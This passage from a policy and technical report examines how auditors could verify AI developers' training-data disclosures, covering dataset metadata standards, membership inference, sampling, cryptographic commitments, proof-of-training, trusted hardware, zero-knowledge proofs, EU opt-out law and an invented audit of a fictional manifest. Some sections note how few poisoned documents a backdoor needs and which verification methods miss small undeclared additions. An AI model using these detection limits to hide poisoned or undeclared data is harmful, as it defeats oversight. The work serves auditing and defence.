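| Share of the training mix | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated element | Judging how datasets combine |

The licence is the one fact that both Croissant and SPDX require, and it is close to the least useful to a safety auditor. The designers had a reason to require it, since their users needed to know what they could legally do with a dataset. But a developer that chose a bland name and description could complete every required field for a collection of virology papers without revealing anything worrying.

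Filling these gaps wouldn't require a new format. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that datasheets need only a few more questions to cover security well, and much the same is true here. Croissant lets anyone add fields from an outside vocabulary, so a group of auditors and developers could define a small vocabulary for safety. It might have fields for the filter's name and version, its threshold, the number of documents before and after filtering, and the training phase. A confidential record could add the identifiers of the removed documents. Agreeing on what the fields mean would be the hard part, as the IETF group has found with "AI training". Software that doesn't support the vocabulary would ignore the new fields, just as many crawlers ignore a Content Signal.

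The EU's public summary would be a good place to start. The Commission, which helped with the G7's list, plans an online form for the summary. If the form saved each answer as a Croissant or SPDX field, a researcher could search all 80 summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's catalogue for a named dataset at once. Providers wouldn't have to disclose anything new, so the usual trade-secret objection wouldn't apply.

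### Who publishes these records

Hugging Face, Kaggle and other repositories offer Croissant records for hundreds of thousands of public datasets, largely because a repository can generate the basic fields from information it already holds. The main machine-learning frameworks can load a dataset from its record. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on the format, names Common Crawl among the new adopters of version 1.1. If developers start citing a record for each Common Crawl archive they use, this could help with the summaries that name Common Crawl without specifying an archive.

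Automatic generation works less well for a dataset's history. A repository can compute a file's fingerprint, but it can't determine why somebody deleted a tenth of the documents before uploading the rest. Bennet presents a tool that tries to fill in SPDX records from user guides, code repositories and Hugging Face pages, and flags conflicts such as different licences for the same data. Even a very good version could only collect what the dataset's makers had written down.

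No leading developer appears to have published a Croissant or SPDX record for the full training set of a flagship model, and the gaps in their public summaries make it unlikely that any has. They almost certainly have the information, though, because training software needs a list of files to load. Each company must therefore have had the beginnings of a manifest on its servers at some point.

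## Checking a disclosure against the model that was trained

Suppose a developer publishes a manifest, a structured list of the datasets it used to train a model. The manifest names forty datasets, none of which contains virology papers. Before relying on it, an auditor has to check that the developer trained on those forty datasets (inclusion) and on nothing else (completeness).

Inclusion is easier to test, because the auditor can take pages from a listed dataset and look for signs that the model learned from them. The auditor can't run this test on data that isn't listed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's. A manifest that listed only the trust's data would be false, even though every test for that data would succeed.

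For some safety claims, an auditor only needs to confirm that the training data included certain material, such as examples of refusing harmful requests. To confirm a negative claim, such as "no virology papers", the auditor needs to know that the disclosure is complete. Finding one virology paper in the training data would disprove the claim, but an auditor can't prove it by testing documents one at a time, however many they test.

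### With only the model

An auditor who has the model but none of its training data can try membership inference, which means estimating from the model's behaviour whether a particular text was in that data. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. If a model predicts a virology paper unusually well, it may have been trained on that paper.

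A model can predict some texts well even if it wasn't trained on them. Stronger methods therefore compare the suspect model with reference models, which are similar models trained without the text. If only the suspect model predicts the text well, the text was probably in its training data.

Researchers often score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text that the developer didn't use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well a strong method could do. Under realistic training conditions its score never reached 0.7, and on their largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. The method did better when a model was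 trained on each text more than once. Training one small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

Results are not much better on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. The best methods, including one of the simplest, averaged 0.68. Scores rose between 1 and 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues had earlier found results barely above chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

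Some earlier papers reported scores of around 0.8, but many of them compared old texts that the model had trained on with newer texts that it hadn't. A method could do well by detecting that the texts came from different periods. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published methods on several such benchmarks without using the model.

A membership test with an AUC well above 0.5 can still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular document was in the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's initial training with some documents swapped in. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for subject and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random. They used the original model as a reference, since it had seen the same data apart from the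 swaps. No real auditor would have such a good reference model.

With that advantage, the main method scored 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, it caught only 3.8 per cent of those the model had been trained on once. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The method would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 1,000 of the others, so more than 99 per cent of the documents it flagged would not have been in the training data.

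Membership inference works much better on repeated documents. At the same error rate, it detected 79 per cent of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Some developers repeat their best pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, so an auditor might detect a heavily repeated source. The traces also mostly remain after later training, with 89 per cent of the average effect left after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

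It also works much better on collections, because small effects add up across documents while random variation tends to cancel out. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 with a reference model trained on the same data as the original in a different order, and 87 with only the public checkpoint from before this stage of training.

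An auditor with a hundred worrying virology papers might therefore learn whether a developer trained on them as a group. But for each paper, the auditor would need a similar one that the developer definitely hadn't used. In the same experiment, scientific papers that the model had never seen also became more predictable, because it had trained on many others like them, and this effect was almost twice as large as the effect of including a paper. Without matched papers, an auditor could easily mistake a model trained on a lot of biology for one trained on those hundred papers.

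Near copies cause a similar problem. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive result from the model alone can't prove a claim about an individual record, because the model may have learned from a near copy. This is a serious weakness in copyright cases, where the owner and source of the copy matter. It matters less to a safety auditor, because a lightly edited copy of a dangerous paper is about as dangerous as the original.

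### When a model completes a text it never saw

A more intuitive test is to give the model the first half of a passage and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. If it does, it seems the passage must have been in the training data.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could complete text that had been deleted from their training data. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

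Many of the surviving completions occurred because the data still contained near copies or fragments of the sequences, or because the sequences were easy to continue, as with counting patterns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B and found that the model had memorised many software licences and other boilerplate. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could design a dataset to produce the effect.

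A model that recites a long passage from an obscure paper has very probably learned from some version of it, though not necessarily an exact copy. A developer could therefore search its training text for exact passages from a list of banned papers, find none and truthfully report this, even though its model can recite some of them. A claim of "no overlap" means little unless the developer specifies how long a match had to be and whether the search covered near copies and paraphrases.

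A failed completion doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data. Shen and colleagues point out that people can't extract every piece of training data from a model, even when they try.

### With a sample of the data

An auditor who can draw random documents from the training data can look for dangerous material directly. The rarer the material is, the more documents they need to draw.

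Let p be the share of bad documents. The chance that one randomly drawn document is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad document, the auditor has to bring this second number down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If one document in 10,000 is bad, the sample has to contain about 30,000 documents. At a minute per document, one person could read them in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

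A backdoor may need no more than 250 poisoned documents. If a dataset of a billion documents contains that many, a sample has to contain about 12 million documents to be likely to include one. Reading them would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people, so software would have to do most of the reading. Software misses some bad documents, and if it recognises only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. At that point the auditor might as well run the software over the entire dataset.

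By the same formula, an auditor who reads 30,000 random documents and finds none harmful can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 in the dataset are harmful. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost 100,000 harmful ones. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had read 30,000 random documents and found no dangerous biology, the claim would sound much more reassuring than it is.

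Auditors can sample fewer documents if they know what topic to search for. If a keyword search narrows a billion documents to a million about biology, and all 250 bad ones are among them, a random sample of about 12,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This works for virology papers but not for poisoned pages, which can be about anything.

The auditor has to draw the sample at random instead of letting the developer choose it. Even then, the sample only shows what is in the files on the developer's server, which may not be the files the model was trained on.

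### With the training record

A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the whole dataset, which makes it hard for the developer to change its account of the data later. A common way to make one is to compute a fingerprint of every document, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single code remains, known as a Merkle root. Changing one character in one document would change this code, but nobody can work out the documents from it.

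*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that starts with such a code. During training, the developer adds entries that record which documents it used in each step and a fingerprint of the resulting model. An auditor can later recompute the codes and check that the entries are consistent. The scheme commits to document IDs, so it protects against changes to the text only if each ID is derived from the text.

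A commitment is easy to make and stops a developer from secretly deleting embarrassing documents before an audit. But the developer still has to keep the documents for the auditor to search. A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data, since a developer can publish the fingerprint of a harmless dataset and train on another.

Re-running part of the training can connect the data to the model. In proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this kind, the developer saved checkpoints (copies of the model at regular intervals) so that someone else could repeat the training between them. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) later found the scheme insecure.

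Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stricter version called proof-of-training-data, which they designed to withstand the published attacks. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint of every document and uses the fingerprints to calculate a seed, a number that determines the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Any change to the data would produce a different seed.
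2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints.
3. After training, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting point and the order match it.
4. The auditor runs quick tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints. For a short time, a model is especially good at predicting data it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it.
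5. The auditor repeats the training for segments that look suspicious, and perhaps for others chosen at random, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

When the quick tests use 1 per cent of the data, they add 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original training run, and repeating segments adds more. Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They also looked for the short-lived memory effect in models of up to a billion parameters and found it clearer in the larger ones.

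In one test, a model was trained on undeclared computer code, equal to 5 per cent of the declared data, during a single segment of training. The memory tests missed the code because auditors can't test for data they don't know about. But the model had changed by a suspicious amount during that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed that the declared data couldn't account for the change.

The protocol can't detect small additions. The auditor repeats only some segments and must tolerate slight differences in the results, because computer chips round numbers differently. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It could expose a developer that had hidden a large virology archive, but probably not one that had hidden a few hundred papers.

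The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to know all the training data in advance. An auditor couldn't use it to check, for example, Moonshot's claim that it removed hacking tasks from reinforcement learning. The auditor also needs suitable hardware. Because the auditor has to see the data, the code and the model, a developer would probably agree only under strict confidentiality.

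### Repeating the training exactly

The auditor has to tolerate some differences because repeating the training usually doesn't give exactly the same result. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) eliminated these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can repeat a step of Open-1B's pre-training on an ordinary computer and get the same result down to the last bit. The Gensyn team published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. A single undeclared document would almost certainly change the fingerprint of the step that used it, so this method can detect the small additions that proof-of-training-data misses.

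Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It is the strongest demonstration so far that outsiders can check whether a training record is complete. But training was about five to seven times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the team used a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, and the model does worse on most standard tests.

Somebody also has to repeat the training steps. The team expects many volunteers to check a few each, because one person couldn't repeat the whole run. An auditor who repeats a tenth of the steps has only a one-in-ten chance of repeating any particular step that used undeclared data. For a small open model, volunteers may well repeat every step. A leading company probably wouldn't accept five times the training cost voluntarily, and it wouldn't let volunteers see its data.

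Repeating the training run exactly also can't show that the listed data is harmless. If someone had poisoned a page in one of Open-1B's public datasets, every step would still match. The auditor would know the list was complete but would still have to search the data for harmful content.

Fine-tuning is a more practical place to start because it usually involves far less data. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning that one company pays another to do. The contractor keeps sealed records, and an auditor reruns selected intervals of the training. For now, the auditor must see the checkpoints and training data for those intervals, but the long-term aim is to check them without revealing private data or the model.

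### Trusting the chip

An auditor doesn't need to repeat the training if the hardware can certify what it did. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this process, called attestation, lets someone elsewhere verify what is running.

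To certify training, the program would also record fingerprints of the data it read and the model it produced. For large generative models, *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a framework of this kind that tracks a dataset's properties through processing and training. Attestation could support a claim that a disclosure is complete, because the program can log everything it reads. But the record has to run unbroken from the model's random initial weights to the finished model. If it starts with an already trained model, the auditor has no assurance about the earlier data.

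Until recently, these protected areas existed mainly on ordinary processors, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). Large-scale training needs graphics processors (GPUs), and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes doing all the training inside a protected ordinary processor as often impractical. It proposes that the protected processor hold the model and spot-check the work of a faster, unprotected GPU.

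Newer GPUs have protected modes of their own. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protection slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. Those figures are for running a finished model. Training will probably slow down more, because the slowdown comes from encrypting data sent between chips, and chips exchange data constantly during training.

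The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to the survey, chip designers have also given up some resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. This is a reasonable compromise for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company and wants to keep its records private, but it's worse for an audit, because the developer being audited may own the building that houses the chips. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the developer rents its computers from an independent company.

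### Proving it with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer would prove that its model resulted from running a stated algorithm on the committed data, while keeping both the data and the model secret. The auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip or repeat the training, and the developer could no longer object that an audit would reveal its secrets.

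These proofs are very slow to generate. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that experts until very recently considered them impractical for large neural networks, and that most early papers dealt with much simpler models. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for networks with millions of parameters. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, even if each step were as small as one of VGG-11's.

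Researchers have since made progress by narrowing what they try to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, covers only fine-tuning. It combines provenance records, which establish the datasets the developer is allowed to use, with proofs of which data the developer actually used.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The main calculations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Because the developer can't change the model after seeing the questions, this is a good defence against tuning a model to a test. But the method doesn't prove the training, despite the "proof of training" in the paper's title, and it reveals nothing about which data the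 developer used, so it can't verify a manifest.

Even an affordable proof of training would not show whether the committed data contains virology papers. The developer would also need to prove that the data contains none, or let the auditor search it.

A willing developer could already combine the cheaper methods by publishing a commitment before training, keeping its data and checkpoints, and letting the auditor search all the data and rerun a few segments of training. The auditor could then reasonably endorse the claim that the developer didn't train on a large virology archive, but not the claim that it trained on no virology papers at all.

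| Method | What it can prove | Access needed | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, one document | Very little, unless the developer repeated the document | The model's token probabilities, ideally with a reference model | Low, but high if the auditor trains reference models | 32 billion parameters |
| Membership inference, a collection | That the developer probably used the collection | The same, plus similar documents it didn't use | Mostly that of obtaining a close reference model | 1 billion |
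| Random sampling | That bad documents are rarer than a certain share | Random documents from the data | 30,000 documents to rule out 1 in 10,000; 12 million to rule out 250 in a billion | Doesn't depend on model size |
| Cryptographic commitment | That the data hasn't changed since a certain date | The published code, and later the data | Very low | Doesn't depend on model size |
| Proof-of-training-data | That the declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments | 124 million for the main tests, 1 billion for the memory effect |
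| Exact repetition | That the repeated steps used only the declared data | The same, with training software built for the purpose | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the repetition | 1.61 billion |
| Attestation by trusted chips | Which program ran and, if it logs them, which data it read | The chip's signed report | Under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model, probably more for training | 70 billion, for running a model |
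| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That the committed data produced the model | Only the proof and the commitments | About 15 minutes per step on VGG-11 | VGG-11, for full training |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The model's score, but nothing about its data | Only the proof and the commitment | 131 seconds for the main calculations | 13 billion |

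## Which features of the opt-out carry over to disclosure

A developer that wants outsiders to check its training data would face questions such as where to publish a record of that data and whether it may keep the data long enough for them to check it. Rightholders, courts and regulators have already dealt with similar questions about the opt-out. Some of their answers suit disclosure, but others would defeat its purpose.

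| Feature | In the opt-out | In a disclosure | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place to look | Crawlers know to check robots.txt first | Auditors would know where to find every manifest | Yes, if somebody else also holds a dated copy |
| Small shared vocabulary | Tells crawlers which uses a rightholder refuses | Would let software compare developers | With more terms, and with numbers |
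| Automatic execution | Software must be able to obey the reservation | Software must be able to test the claim | With that change |
| Reviewed list of protocols | Would tell developers which signals to read | Would tell developers which formats to write | As it is |
| Silence | Permits mining | Must count as a breach | No, the rule has to be reversed |
| Speaker and incentive | A rightholder states a wish and wants developers to notice it | A developer reports facts that may harm it | No |
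| Level of detail | One line can cover a whole site | Some questions need an entry for every document | No |
| Date and version | Usually missing | Essential | No, a disclosure has to add them |
| Lawful access | A condition that nobody has to document | A field for every source | With that change |
| Retention of copies | Companies must delete copies once mining ends | Auditors may need evidence years later | No, unless fingerprints or a sealed copy survive |

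### A place, a vocabulary and a list

Crawlers can find robots.txt because it has the same address on every website. Manifests would be as easy to find if every provider used an address such as `/.well-known/training-manifest.json`. Auditors could follow new versions of a manifest through a web feed, which the Code of Practice already suggests for crawler policies. Its signatories commit to publishing how their crawlers handle robots.txt and to notifying rightholders automatically of changes, according to the Code's text in Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank's answer to the Commission's survey on opt-out protocols.

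Whereas a shop that edits its robots.txt changes only its own instructions, a developer that edits an old training-data manifest changes the evidence auditors rely on. An independent body that is likely to last should therefore hold a dated copy. Open Future reports that the Do Not Train registry, run by the start-up Spawning, is no longer publicly accessible, even though rightholders submitted several million entries to it.

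The opt-out's vocabulary is small because a refusal such as `train-ai=n` is a complete instruction. A disclosure such as `hazard-filter=yes` would also need to state which filter was used, how strict it was and how much it removed. Who writes the vocabulary also matters. Cooper finds it notable that the signal backed by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic has no equivalent preference for search, although two of the four represent almost the entire web search market. The omission may be innocent, since the working group has found search harder to define than training. Still, auditors should help write any disclosure vocabulary, because it may otherwise lack terms for whatever developers least want to report.

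The Hamburg appeal court asked whether software could interpret a reservation and leave the work alone. A disclosure contains no instructions for software to follow, so the equivalent test is whether software can check the claim, for example by comparing a collection date with the date of a benchmark or looking up a fingerprint. A strict format requirement is also fairer to developers than to rightholders, because AI companies employ engineers and already have their data in files that software can read. The UK government shelved its own opt-out plan after a consultation in which, Out-Law News reports, respondents raised concerns about the burden on individual creators and small firms.

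The Commission's planned list of accepted protocols would work even better for disclosure than for opt-outs. Crawlers have to read every signal on an opt-out list, which is why the Disruptive Competition Project warns of higher compliance costs. With a list of disclosure formats, each developer would choose one, and auditors' software could convert between them. The Commission could reuse its survey questions about whether each protocol was mature, workable at scale and resistant to tampering, among other things. Regular reviews would also be useful, since by the time Open Future answered the survey, nobody seemed to be maintaining ai.txt, one of the seven protocols the survey covered.

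### Silence, and who is speaking

Article 4 permits mining of a website that has no opt-out. If developers could also leave disclosure fields blank without penalty, they would do best to skip every awkward one, so a blank field has to count as a breach. Developers would still need honest ways not to answer. A field could accept "none", "unknown" or, if an auditor can see the answer, "withheld from the public", but it shouldn't accept "may include".

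*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a resolution the European Parliament passed in March 2026, calls for a harsher copyright rule. If a provider hadn't fully met its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used a rightholder's work unless it proved otherwise. A provider that lost would also pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs. This presumption might have helped Like Company, which had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles.

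Without waiting for a law, an auditor can adopt a version of this rule by assuming that a model was trained on dangerous biology unless the developer shows otherwise, and recommending matching safeguards. But the assumption adds no burden for a developer that already planned those safeguards, and it won't help anyone find illegal images or poisoned pages. A penalty for leaving the field blank would still be necessary.

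The law on opt-outs offers little guidance on false statements, because a rightholder can hardly be wrong about its own wishes. A disclosure needs a signature from someone with authority to bind the company, so that the company can't later blame a false statement on a web editor's mistake.

A disclosure also can't be as short as an opt-out. One line in robots.txt can cover a million pages because the owner wants the same thing for all of them, but somebody may have poisoned a few of a developer's million pages, so the disclosure has to identify each one. Parliament wants an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* says that this and Parliament's demand for crawling records don't sound "entirely realistic". SCL is probably right about the list of works, since a developer would have to establish which of several billion pages are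 protected, but a safety auditor doesn't need to know that. A list of files with their fingerprints is much easier to produce, because software can compile it as the data arrives. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for ten billion documents take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

### A log of how the developer reached each source

A disclosure could turn the condition of lawful access into a field that records how the developer reached each source, which reservation its crawler found, and when. This is an entry from such a reservation log, for an invented crawler and a Czech shop:

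```
{
  "site": "kolo-shop.example",
  "crawler": "TarnwickBot",
  "visited": "2026-03-12T09:14:05Z",
  "route": "open web",
  "robots_txt": "4be1d7...",
  "other_signals_checked": ["TDMRep", "page headers"],
  "training_opt_out": "none found",
  "pages_kept": 412
}
```

The `robots_txt` line is a fingerprint of the exact file that the crawler read, and the developer would also keep the file itself. The `route` line could instead record a licence, a purchase, a login or a download from another organisation. One entry for each visit to a site is enough, so the log would be tiny compared with the pages.

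Unlike most of what a developer does with its data, a crawl leaves records outside the company. The crawled site has a server log, and Common Crawl may have archived the same robots.txt that month. The developer's log of opt-outs is therefore probably the easiest part of a disclosure to verify. The AI Office could pick sites at random from that log and check whether the developer honoured their opt-outs, instead of reading its opt-out policy.

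Data protection authorities would also have a use for the log. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports that the European Data Protection Board tells developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, in guidelines that were open for comment until 30 October. Rijo also reports Szpunar's view that a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots to fetch an article.

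The European Parliament wants AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling, mainly for chatbots that fetch pages while answering. It also wants evidence of opt-out compliance to go to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. A log for training would modestly extend both ideas.

The crawl log has gaps. A developer can omit visits by an unnamed bot, and the visited site's server log would record them without identifying the developer. For a dataset that someone else crawled, the developer would have to link to the supplier's log or enter "unknown". If the data came from Common Crawl, the developer could reconstruct much of the log from the archived robots.txt files.

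Companies will object that keeping the log means collecting evidence against themselves. This is true of companies that ignore opt-outs, so the log has to be compulsory. It also gives companies that respect opt-outs a good defence against site owners who opted out only after the crawl.

### Deleting the data and auditing it later

The duty to delete copies once mining ends conflicts with investigations that can take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A company could lawfully delete its data long before that limit expires.

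The simplest remedy is to compute fingerprints and filter scores before deleting anything. A rightholder would have a very weak case for calling an ordinary fingerprint a copy of the work, because nobody can rebuild a novel from 32 bytes. The codes in the proposed opt-out registry, which also match edited copies, reflect more of a work's content. Even so, according to Out-Law News, the registry study says a registry of them would not be "a repository of digital assets". Wolters Kluwer explains that anyone can compute these codes without uploading the file to somebody else's server. Computing them is also automated analysis of the text, so a developer can reasonably treat it as part of the mining that Article 4 permits.

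Nobody can search text fingerprints by topic, so if biologists identify a new kind of dangerous research in 2028, an auditor will need the text itself to check whether the training data included it.

One solution is for the developer to keep an encrypted copy of the data and split the key with an independent body, so that neither can open the copy alone and they open it only for an audit. Text is easy to store, since ten trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

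Keeping a sealed copy is harder to justify legally. Nobody mines the copy while it stays sealed, so a rightholder could argue that keeping it isn't "necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". The developer could reply that an audit is itself mining, but this is only a partial answer. The auditor would be the one mining, perhaps years later, and the owner of a site that had opted out in the meantime could argue that the reservation covers any copies the auditor makes. The auditor might answer that a search on the developer's premises creates only temporary copies. EU law has a separate exception for some temporary copies, and recital 9, in W3C's extracts, confirms that it still applies to mining. This argument is reasonable, but a cautious company wouldn't want to be the first to test it in court.

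Article 3 does not get around the problem. It lets research bodies keep copies to verify their results, but only copies they made for their own research. A company that gave its data to a university would be making new copies for another purpose. Even researchers are unsure how far they can share, and Creative Commons has asked the Commission to clarify that researchers may make mined datasets available so that others can reproduce their work.

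Amending Article 4(2) to let companies keep a sealed copy for audits that the law provides for would be cleaner. There is an opportunity to do so because the European Commission is preparing a review of the directive, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). Rightholders would worry that the copy could leak or be used to train the next model. Sharing the key reduces both risks but does not remove them. But rightholders have their own reason to want the copy kept, since deleting it also destroys the best evidence that a developer used their work.

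Until the law changes, a developer in the EU can invite the auditor to inspect its training copies before it deletes them. A developer that trained in the United States has less of an excuse for deleting its copies, because on the minimalist reading Article 4 never applied to them.

### An invented manifest and its audit

Tarnwick, an invented company, trains a language model on four sources and publishes this signed manifest:

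```
{
  "model": "Tarnwick-2",
  "version": "1.0",
  "signed": "Chief Technology Officer, 2026-06-01",
  "complete": true,
  "restricted_part": "b71e09...",
  "sources": [
    { "name": "web", "route": "own crawler",
      "collected": ["2026-02-01", "2026-03-31"],
      "phase": "pre-training", "hazard_filter": "none" },
    { "name": "open-papers 3.0", "route": "public download",
      "phase": "pre-training",
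      "hazard_filter": "bio-screen 1.4, threshold 0.8",
      "papers_before": 6000000, "papers_after": 5940000 },
    { "name": "withheld from public", "route": "licence",
      "phase": "pre-training", "hazard_filter": "none" },
    { "name": "practice questions", "route": "synthetic",
      "generator": "Tarnwick-1",
      "phase": "reinforcement learning", "hazard_filter": "none" }
  ]
}
```

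The code after `restricted_part` is a cryptographic commitment to the files that only the auditor sees. Those files include the reservation log, a fingerprint of every document, the identifiers of the removed papers, the name of the licensed journal archive, the instructions given to Tarnwick-1, and the training text and checkpoints.

In October the Czech shop complains that Tarnwick ignored its opt-out. Tarnwick's log shows that its crawler visited on 12 March and found no opt-out. That entry is correct. The shop's server log also shows the visit, the robots.txt that Common Crawl archived in March has the same fingerprint as the one Tarnwick logged, and the opt-out line first appeared in September.

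The auditor then draws 300 sites at random from those whose robots.txt Common Crawl also archived that month. The fingerprints match for 296 of them. The other four sites changed their files between the two visits, and their owners' records support Tarnwick's version. Tarnwick did not ignore any opt-out recorded in the 300 entries. With no bad entry among 300, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 entries for such sites is bad. This check passes, although it doesn't cover copies of the shop's pages on other sites.

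The auditor downloads the public dataset, runs the same filter at the same threshold and gets the same 60,000 removed papers, which confirms that Tarnwick described its filter accurately. To test whether the filter removed dangerous biology, a biologist lists 200 papers that she considers dangerous. The filter removed 188 of them and missed three, and the other nine were never in the dataset.

To estimate how many other dangerous papers the filter missed, the auditor draws 3,000 at random from the 900,000 biology papers that remain, and finds no dangerous ones. By the sampling formula, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous, which could still mean almost 900 papers. The auditor also looks up the 188 removed papers among the fingerprints for the web crawl, which Tarnwick didn't filter, and finds 17 of them on university websites. Tarnwick-2 was therefore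 trained on 17 papers that Tarnwick had removed from another source.

This check lets the auditor confirm that Tarnwick ran the filter it described, but not that the model has never seen the papers. If Tarnwick had written "hazardous biology removed" instead of naming a filter and a source, its statement would have been false.

**Is the list complete?** The stored data matches the commitment, so nobody has changed it since June. The auditor reruns 20 of the 1,000 segments of pre-training, and the results agree with Tarnwick's checkpoints within the usual tolerance. But if Tarnwick had used undeclared documents in five segments, the auditor would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of rerunning at least one of those segments. Even then, the auditor might not have noticed a small addition. The method doesn't cover the reinforcement learning.

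This check fails, even though nothing suggests that Tarnwick lied. The auditor should report that completeness is unproven. The line `"complete": true` is still useful, because an engineer who knows of a fifth source can report the signed and dated statement to the AI Office as false.

### Box-ticking, small developers and secrets

Omissions are easier to hide in prose than in a form with separate fields. Tarnwick had to enter "none" three times under `hazard_filter`, and one of those entries led the auditor to the 17 papers. In a paragraph about its commitment to safety, Tarnwick could have described the filter on the scientific papers and left out the web crawl. More fields may still produce more empty answers, judging by the public summaries under the AI Act, since companies learn what passes and write exactly that. The best protection is to ask mainly for facts that somebody can check,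 and to check some of them.

The cost to small developers is a more serious concern. Training software can generate most of a manifest, and a team that fine-tunes another developer's model could link to the original manifest and list only its own additions. Small teams that use public data have already written the highest-graded EU summaries. The expensive parts are the sealed copy, the reruns and the auditor's time, and lawmakers should require these based on the model's capabilities rather than the company's headcount. The EU template requires a shorter list of domains from small firms. This makes sense for copyright, because a small firm probably crawls fewer works, but less sense for safety, because a small firm's model is as easy to poison as a large one's.

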